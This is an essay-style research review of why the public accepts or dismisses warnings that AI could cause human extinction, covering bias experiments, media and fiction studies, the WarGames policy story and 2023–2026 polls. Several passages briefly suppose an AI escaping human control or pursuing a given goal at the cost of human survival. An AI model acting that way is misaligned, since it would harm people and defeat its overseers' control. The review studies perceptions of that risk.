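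In the 1998 experiment that launched the theory, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing seven activities either tomorrow or next year. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* explains that people who imagined moving into a new flat next year more often thought of "starting a new life", while those who imagined moving tomorrow thought of packing boxes. Researchers have since published hundreds of experiments on the theory.

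In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment and three related ones with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each action. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means distance made people's answers more abstract.

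| Kind of distance | Original experiment | 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | (new design) | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | (new design) | 0.03 |

With a difference of 0.92, a random person thinking about next year would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about tomorrow about 74% of the time. If the difference is 0.08, this falls to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The negative result for social closeness disappeared once the researchers accounted for some descriptions sounding more pleasant than others.

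Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or were not reading in their first language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They also report a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. These objections are serious, but they concern one project, and other teams have also had trouble reproducing the theory's results. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly chosen published studies, with 6,513 participants in total, in which 19 of the 20 failed to replicate. An earlier large experiment, *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?*, found an effect in the expected direction, but according to Calderon and colleagues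 it was much smaller than the original. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people link abstract words with the future but mostly not with the past, although the past can be just as remote.

Distance in time may therefore affect how abstractly people think, but the effect is probably too small to explain why large numbers of people ignore a danger. People may still care less about distant harm than about harm tomorrow, for reasons that don't depend on abstract thinking. Many experiments with money show that people prefer to have good things sooner, and people may also reasonably leave a distant problem to those who will know more about it. None of the large replications included questions about AI.

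### Underestimating growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured it in 1975 by showing people yearly values of an imaginary pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asking what it would be five years later. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, about two-thirds of participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did experience of growth in their daily work.

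The same mistake appears in household finances. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) used American surveys that asked people to estimate the total repayments on $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and the interest rate those repayments implied. If the payments add up to $1,200, many people answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Nearly everyone guessed too low. People who made larger errors also borrowed more and saved less, even among households with similar incomes and education.

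During the first wave of Covid-19 in March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought cases were rising by a steady amount rather than exponentially. People who were taught how to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. In another experiment during the pandemic, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they read how many days cases took to double than when they read a daily growth rate. Experiments over almost fifty years have found exponential growth bias in several countries and with different tasks, which makes it the best supported of the explanations for why people underestimate a new danger.

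It is easy to see how it could affect judgements of AI. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person 60 minutes, and that this length doubles every four months. Someone who expects steady progress might instead add 30 minutes every four months:

| Time from now | Doubling | Adding 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 2 hours |
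| 12 months | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 4 hours |

After four months the two forecasts are so close that a casual observer could not tell which was right, but after two years they differ by a factor of 16.

Researchers who study growth bias tell participants, or at least imply, that the growth will continue, but people disagree about whether AI's growth will continue. A person who expects 2.5 hours next year may be bad at calculating doublings or may think that progress is about to slow down, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone. The superforecasters could certainly calculate a doubling, so the bias is more likely to affect members of the public, but researchers do not appear to have tested for it in forecasts of AI.

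### How bad extinction seems

People might also neglect a danger because they do not think the outcome would be especially bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the three in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Parfit thought it was greater between the last two, because only extinction removes all future generations.

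Most participants disagreed with him, but small changes to the question altered the result. The table gives the share who thought the last step, from 80% to everyone, was the greater difference:

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | |
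| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Survivors would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the deaths and forget the lost future. The reminder supports this, since it only pointed out that humanity could have a long future if it survived. But even with the reminder, about half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans did not share Parfit's view. Their disagreement was reasonable, because to someone who cares mainly about people already alive, the first six billion deaths can matter more than the last two billion.

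These results also can't explain why anyone would ignore a risk of extinction, since a danger that could kill 80% of humanity would be reason enough to act. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78% called human extinction bad. Asked whether people need to prevent it, they gave an average answer of 6 out of 7.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely human extinction is. The median answer was a 5% chance this century among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. An earlier survey of 80 specialists had produced a median of 6%. The typical participant therefore saw extinction as a real possibility, and 92% of the Americans thought people could do something to reduce the risk. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including AI.

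Participants nevertheless wanted the probability to be much higher before making the prevention of extinction society's top priority. The median was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. When American participants ranked eight public issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. That half needed a probability of 9.5% to put extinction first, compared with 20% for the others. But the two groups gave the same answers when they had to divide resources between extinction and ordinary problems. In the other experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Their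 priorities did not change, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

Parts of the data suggest that many people have hardly thought about the subject, so the stability of these priorities may not mean that people hold them firmly. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but 71% gave numbers implying that extinction was too unlikely to deserve that place. At least a third must therefore have contradicted themselves. The two experiments used the same seven-point scale two months apart, yet one untreated group slightly favoured work on extinction and the other slightly favoured ordinary problems.

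### Habits that exaggerate danger

Some habits of judgement make people believe frightening stories too easily. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a detailed story is more likely than a simpler one that it includes. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 88 students as a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations when she was a student. They found that 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

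Critics have suggested that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Another experiment, which Yudkowsky describes, rules this out. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 by choosing a sequence of colours that then came up. One option was a sequence of five rolls, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Of 125 students, 65% chose the longer sequence, although the shorter one was certain to win whenever the longer one did. The longer one looked more like the die because it had more green in it.

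Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. People make this error less often when they think in numbers of cases, such as how many out of 100.

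The conjunction fallacy should make readers cautious about any detailed story of how AI takes over. If a scenario has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the whole scenario has a 48% chance, but most readers will feel it is more likely than that. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has far more than seven steps.

Yudkowsky, who believes the danger is real, points out that misjudging combined probabilities can also make people complacent. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If a disaster could occur in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Detailed reassurances are also risky, because a plan that needs all five of its safeguards to work fails if any one of them does. The fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust particular stories, whether they end well or badly, and to ask how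 many different paths lead to the same result.

Hindsight bias makes past sceptics look more foolish than they were. In an experiment based on a real court case, participants had to decide whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Only 24% of those who knew just what the city had known thought it should have, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had occurred. Telling people to ignore the outcome made no difference. Anyone who reads Newcomb on flying machines or Rutherford on atomic power today also knows the outcome.

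Yudkowsky's 2006 survey of these biases was a draft for a book about global catastrophes, and nearly all of it is about why people might misjudge such catastrophes. A sceptic could write a similar survey of why people join alarming movements. People can use a list of biases to decide where to check their reasoning, but not to determine which side of an argument has made the error.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

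The largest experiments on AI tested a complaint from its critics that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. Each of these participants saw five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. A control group saw none. Participants in the first experiment then rated AI's capabilities. Those in the second rated the likelihood of various outcomes within ten years and their importance, and those in the third rated capabilities, likelihood and importance.

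The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people still thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe. They expected the two to matter about equally if they happened, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. They might have had milder disasters in mind, or a ten-point scale might be too narrow to show the difference.

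Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But the result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which fits the data better than their paper's title does.

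The experiments measured what people thought a few minutes after reading headlines, not what governments or funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people describe AI, accepts the finding as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from other problems, but says it could still take money, expertise and regulators' time away from those problems. A small agency has more trouble investigating two problems at once than a person has worrying about both.

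A much smaller study measured the effect of a full argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, before questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

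The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not move at all: 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

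| Earlier familiarity | People | Higher afterwards | Lower afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

These results are weak evidence that the argument convinces people only until they know enough to see its faults. The expert row contains ten people, two of whom changed their minds. People who have heard an argument many times also have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, whether or not it is a good one. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before.

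The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of sitting in a room with worried people or answering the same question twice. One of its two authors was also the speaker. The audience was already unusually concerned. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and half of them are missing from the comparison. The results show that a public talk can raise concern among people who are already concerned, but they provide little evidence about how one affects people who think the idea is science fiction.

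The language people use about AI may also affect how they judge it. Critics say that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make programs sound like characters in a story and inflate both hopes and fears. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions that described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and the other half read versions that referred to "mechanisms" instead.

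The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures, including views on who is to blame for harm, whether people will lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. For 12 of them, the data favoured no meaningful effect of wording, and the result for the other was unclear. The experiment covered only a single reading session, so years of such language might still have an influence.

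To test whether any text could change people's minds in one session, the researchers also gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet. Its articles covered catastrophic risks, and one compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less faith in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For faith in safety testing, the ratio was 37.

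The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the belief closest to the warnings themselves. One reason may be that the statements about control differed before and after the reading, so a change in the questions could hide a change in opinion. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a group that had read something else. Such articles can also make readers dislike AI without convincing them that it will ever escape human control. The researchers in the three studies did not ask participants who doubted the danger why they doubted it, so the results do not show whether those participants found it absurd, thought it was far off, or had weighed the arguments and disagreed.

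## What studies of news and fiction show

Most people in those experiments had probably seen films about dangerous machines and read news about AI for years before they took part. Commentators often use this background to explain how people react to warnings. Some think films make the danger look silly, while others think films are the main reason anyone believes in it.

Researchers use content analysis to measure what newspapers and films contain. They choose a sample, write rules for classifying the articles or films, and have several coders apply the rules separately. If the coders often disagree, the rules are too vague. Suppose coders read 1,000 articles and find that 50 mention human extinction. The researchers can report that share as 5%, but they can't report how readers reacted, since a subscriber may have skipped all 50 or read one and dismissed it. The share also depends on the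 rules, such as whether a joke about *The Terminator* counts as a mention.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They picked out about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was. The workers also chose the hopes and fears each paragraph expressed from a list that included losing control of powerful AI.

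Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Some of the later articles attributed this fear to scientists. One from 2009 described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had helped lead a scientific panel on the long-term future of AI that made the newspaper's front page that year.

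The rise began from a low level, and in thirty years the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control, fewer than eight a year on average. Because such mentions were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers had marked it as expressing the fear. They checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted did not express that concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed these mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. If the same error rate applied to losing control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be false. Such errors make the yearly figures unreliable, but they would not produce a rising trend unless they became more common over time.

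A larger problem here is that the definition of losing control gave two film scenarios as examples, Skynet (the computer network in *The Terminator*) and *Ex Machina*, so the category combines references to films with warnings from scientists. Other results on fiction are mixed. The newspaper's own subject labels linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, but the workers found that a growing share of AI articles discussed the role of AI in fiction.

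To see whether the newspaper reflected wider opinion, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on five years of Reddit posts. Mentions of losing control rose there too. But Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and they may have been discussing the same news stories. Although the paper's title refers to public perception, Fast and Horvitz admitted that they could not easily tell whether their trends hold for the public at large.

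### Industry's share of British news

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), published by Oxford University's Reuters Institute. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives. More of the sources quoted came from industry than from any other group. The researchers concluded that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

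Readers of such coverage would mostly have seen AI presented as a product. That could make a warning about human survival sound out of place, even without the influence of films. It could also encourage the suspicion that people who make large claims about AI are selling it, which is one of the four grounds for dismissal. Both effects are plausible, but a count of articles cannot confirm either. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) went on to examine which academics appeared in AI news, and described the public conversation as "part hype, part hysteria, part thoughtful debate".

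All of these studies ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they describe news about a technology that few readers had knowingly used. They cannot show how often journalists in 2025 and 2026 mentioned extinction, whom they quoted about it, or how many still illustrated it with an image of the Terminator. A newer count would be useful here only if it separated writers who use the film to explain a warning from those who use it to mock one.

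### Machines in stories

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* came out of four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers and scholars of literature and film. The announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts Western stories, in which intelligent machines are mostly aggressive figures like the Terminator, with Japanese ones, in which they are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. This contrast is based on the judgement of people who know the stories well rather than on a count, and exceptions are easy to find, such as the Western robots R2-D2 and WALL-E.

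The Royal Society also wanted more varied portrayals so that the public would have confidence in AI's potential. That aim makes sense if the frightening stories are misleading, but if some point to a real danger, more confidence would be a mistake.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

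| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Whether a hope turns into the corresponding fear depends on who has control. An army with intelligent weapons has dominance, for example, but faces an uprising if it loses control of them. The catalogue shows which ideas recur, but not how many people have come across each one or find it convincing.

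Some arguments about superintelligence don't fit the last pair well. A machine could lack the docility Good hoped for without resenting anyone, if it pursued a goal people had given it and their survival got in the way. Filmmakers have good reasons to prefer an uprising, since a character with a face and a motive makes a better villain than a badly chosen goal.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and a colleague then asked a representative sample of the British public about the eight ideas. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The ideas about automation were the most familiar, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than people. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, easier lives and longer lives. The public therefore knew the stories, and most people who knew the frightening ones did not find them merely amusing.

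### From a film to an opinion

Someone who hears that machines might escape human control could remember this happening in a film and dismiss the warning as entertainment. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a column in the London newspaper City AM, comes close to this. It discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that uses up the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The columnist calls the scenario absurd and "very early science fiction indeed", because it resembles *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem from 1797.

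The resemblance to Goethe's poem is real, but it doesn't help the columnist's case. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The broom has no wish to harm him, so the poem is closer to Bostrom's point than the columnist's summary, in which the machines "will be hostile to us". The column also gives a reason unrelated to fiction, that AI had so far shown no hint of general intelligence. Readers can check that claim against the evidence, but they can't tell from a story's age whether it could happen.

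Fiction could also lead people to believe such claims, because a film supplies a complete scenario that is easy to picture. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), may have spread the idea that machines might become too intelligent to control. National Geographic credits HAL with planting that idea, but it is older than the film. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had robots exterminating humanity in 1920, and Good, a scientist, published his argument in 1965, before advising Stanley Kubrick on the film.

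Third, a film can make people watch for the wrong danger. Someone who expects armed robots with red eyes may feel reassured when none appear. Similarly, *Prey* drew attention to escaping swarms, while Drexler was more worried about weapons.

The best-known experiments on how stories persuade are in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock. They use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, which they measured with a questionnaire in four experiments with a total of 698 participants. In one story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied and noticed fewer parts that seemed false. In the last experiment, readers whose instructions made absorption harder adopted fewer of the story's beliefs.

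It generally made no difference to readers' beliefs whether Green and Brock presented a story as fact or as fiction. If people automatically discounted whatever they knew to be invented, the fiction label should have weakened the story's effect. But murders in shopping centres, like the one in the story, do happen, and the experiments did not test whether readers also absorb beliefs from a story about events that nobody has ever seen.

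The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment on a subject closer to AI, weapons that choose their own targets. They explained in Good Authority, a political science publication, that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots" to attract attention, and that journalists have taken up the theme. Their results, published in 2018, were mixed. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. Among heavy viewers, the link was stronger if the researchers reminded them of such films before asking for their views. References to films in news reports about the campaign had little effect.

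The first result is only a correlation, since people who choose to watch such films may already differ from others. The reminder is better evidence, because the researchers decided who received it. If thinking about films made people dismiss the danger, it should have reduced opposition to the weapons, and neither result suggests that it did. However, autonomous weapons are easier to take seriously than superintelligence. Armies already had drones and guided missiles, so nobody had to rely on a film to believe that such machines were possible.

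For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter also interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events. Interviews and observation can show how people use science fiction when arguing for a treaty, but not whether their audience would have reacted differently without it.

In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that stories about oppressive future societies made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, so critics cannot assume that films about AI make the public passive or cynical.

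The experiments are better evidence that fiction leads people to believe claims than that it leads people to dismiss them, but none tested whether a film changes anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. Few people mention science fiction when pollsters ask about their reasons, which is some evidence against a strong effect in either direction. The same person can also dismiss an idea as fiction and later believe it, as Szilard did when he read Wells's novel as mere fiction and then recognised the danger it described in his own physics.

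### WarGames and Reagan's directive

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) argues that the film directly influenced American policy. He draws on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

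President Reagan saw the film at Camp David the day after it opened. At a White House meeting the following week, he described the plot to his security advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after the first meeting, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

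The papers that survive from those months let readers check part of this account. A CIA official's note of 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes a working group that was rewriting a directive from 1977. A member of the National Security Council staff had set the group up. The main steps were these:

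| Date | Event | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches the film | Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there |
| 8 June | Reagan questions Vessey | Kaplan |
| About 15 June | Vessey answers | Kaplan |
| 29 August | The working group first meets | The CIA note |
| 6 September | A second meeting discusses a draft that covers computers as well as telecommunications | The CIA note |
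| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | The directive itself |

The timing fits Kaplan's account well. The 1977 directive concerned telecommunications, and the CIA official noted that adding computers significantly changed its scope. The subject had widened by late summer, and the president's question could well be why. But the film isn't mentioned in the note, the draft or the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The final text's opening paragraph attributes the problem to the spread of microelectronics and says that foreign nations already exploit such systems extensively. Officials rarely cite a film in a national security document, so the omission is only weak evidence against the film's influence.

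Any one of several other developments could have led officials to add computers to the draft. The Pentagon had issued rules on computer security in December 1972, which the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) later replaced. The CIA's *Minutes of the Working Group Meeting 16 August 1983* (1983) record a briefing on a separate project to survey the most critical computers of all the intelligence agencies. The same month, the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

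Experts had shaped the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into computers on a network. Kaplan writes that Ware's warnings "went unheeded for decades", which is too strong given the Pentagon's rules of 1972. When the screenwriters asked Ware whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's. He could answer within a week because he already knew that American spies were breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications.

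Most later accounts depend on Kaplan. The Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan discusses cyber warfare secrecy* summarises a talk he gave at West Point, and MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* reprints passages from his book, so neither independently confirms his account. The magazine also wrongly reports that the committee created by the directive was never formed. It did exist, and it later continued under other names.

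Its interview with Weinberg adds a separate witness, who confirms the screening and that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress. But Weinberg remembers Reagan taking a different lesson from it, about the danger of nuclear weapons, and says films did not change Reagan's policies on those weapons or on the Soviet Union. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, says the film reached Camp David so quickly because the Reagans had been regular dinner guests of his parents and he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

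Reagan's question was ambiguous because *WarGames* contains two dangers. An outsider can get into a military computer, and a machine with control of the missiles keeps playing after the boy wants to stop. NSDD-145 covers break-ins and interception but not machines that control weapons, so the film's warning about AI, though central to the plot, had no visible effect on the directive. Officials acted on the danger that experts already understood and could confirm. Nobody could confirm a warning about superintelligence in a week by asking what spies were already doing.

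The film's influence on Congress is easier to see because legislators discussed it openly. According to MEL Magazine, committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984. Stephanie Schulte, quoted in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, found that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. Representative Jack Brooks objected to the part of Reagan's directive that put the National Security Agency, a spy agency, in charge of civilian computers, and sponsored a law that overrode it.

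David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this kind of influence the "WarGames effect". He thinks scientists advise film-makers partly to frighten the public into supporting their cause. He says that advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space heading for the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around the subject, and that officials then took it more seriously. Real events also contributed, since in July 1994 astronomers had watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth.

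Stories about influential films are as selective as lists of failed predictions. The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched includes five from the second half of July 1982 alone, and nobody seems to have traced a directive to any of those five.

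## What polls find about how many people dismiss the risk

Very few people give science fiction as their reason for rejecting warnings about AI. The most direct evidence comes from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One explanation could count under several themes:

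| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will cause extinction much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that misuse AI are a greater danger than rogue AI |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down a text message reliably |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | A program does only what people programmed it to do |
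| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | A machine without emotions has no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | People who worry watch too many films |

The 2.9% who mentioned science fiction amount to ten people, less than 1% of the whole sample. Others may have had the same thought without using the term. One person rejected "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis", an answer that Rethink Priorities lists under human control. Even if everyone who denied extinction, called AI incapable of harm, expected people to control it or mentioned science fiction was dismissing the risk as a story, they would make up only about 12% of the sample.

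The table includes three of the four grounds for dismissal, all but the charge of insincerity. The most common objection, that other threats rank above AI, is not one of the four. Someone who ranks climate change above AI may still think AI is dangerous, and the statement probably encouraged such answers by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Younger people gave this objection more often than older people (43% to 28%).

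People may form an opinion first, perhaps from a general feeling about technology, and look for a reason only when a researcher asks for one, so the reasons they give are not always the causes of their opinions. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this, and adds that people with several objections might still disagree after someone answered the one they mentioned. An experiment could correct the belief that a program does only what people programmed it to do. If opinions about the danger stayed the same, that belief was probably not their cause.

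The sample was not representative of the country, and some of the answers are now out of date. The complaint about Siri is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at some companies. Another respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and said that people were still here 39 years later. That objection is as good now as when it was made, because it is about the record of such warnings rather than the state of the technology.

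### Concern since 2023

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording. Concern was common as soon as the warnings became widely known, and it seems to have fallen and then risen again.

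The later rise came mostly from one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% | 44% |

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a broader question. In its June 2026 survey, 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 45% in 2023. Among conservative Republicans, the share fell by 14 points. These changes largely cancelled out, so the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The survey preceded the warnings of September 2026, so they can't explain the increase among liberals.

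Liberals and conservatives may have moved in different directions because they followed politicians and commentators they trusted, especially once President Trump opposed slowing AI down. This is more likely than a simple response to progress in AI, since both groups had seen the same three years of progress and should then have moved in the same direction. The polls don't test this explanation, and the two groups may also have read different news.

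The size of the political gap depends on the question. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views did not closely follow partisanship in a YouGov survey from the same week. Clearer Thinking, which asked people about 16 worries, found no significant effect of politics on overall concern, and demographic differences explained only 8% of the variation. Some people may choose a label such as "very serious" to express a political position, while averaging over many worries hides such political differences.

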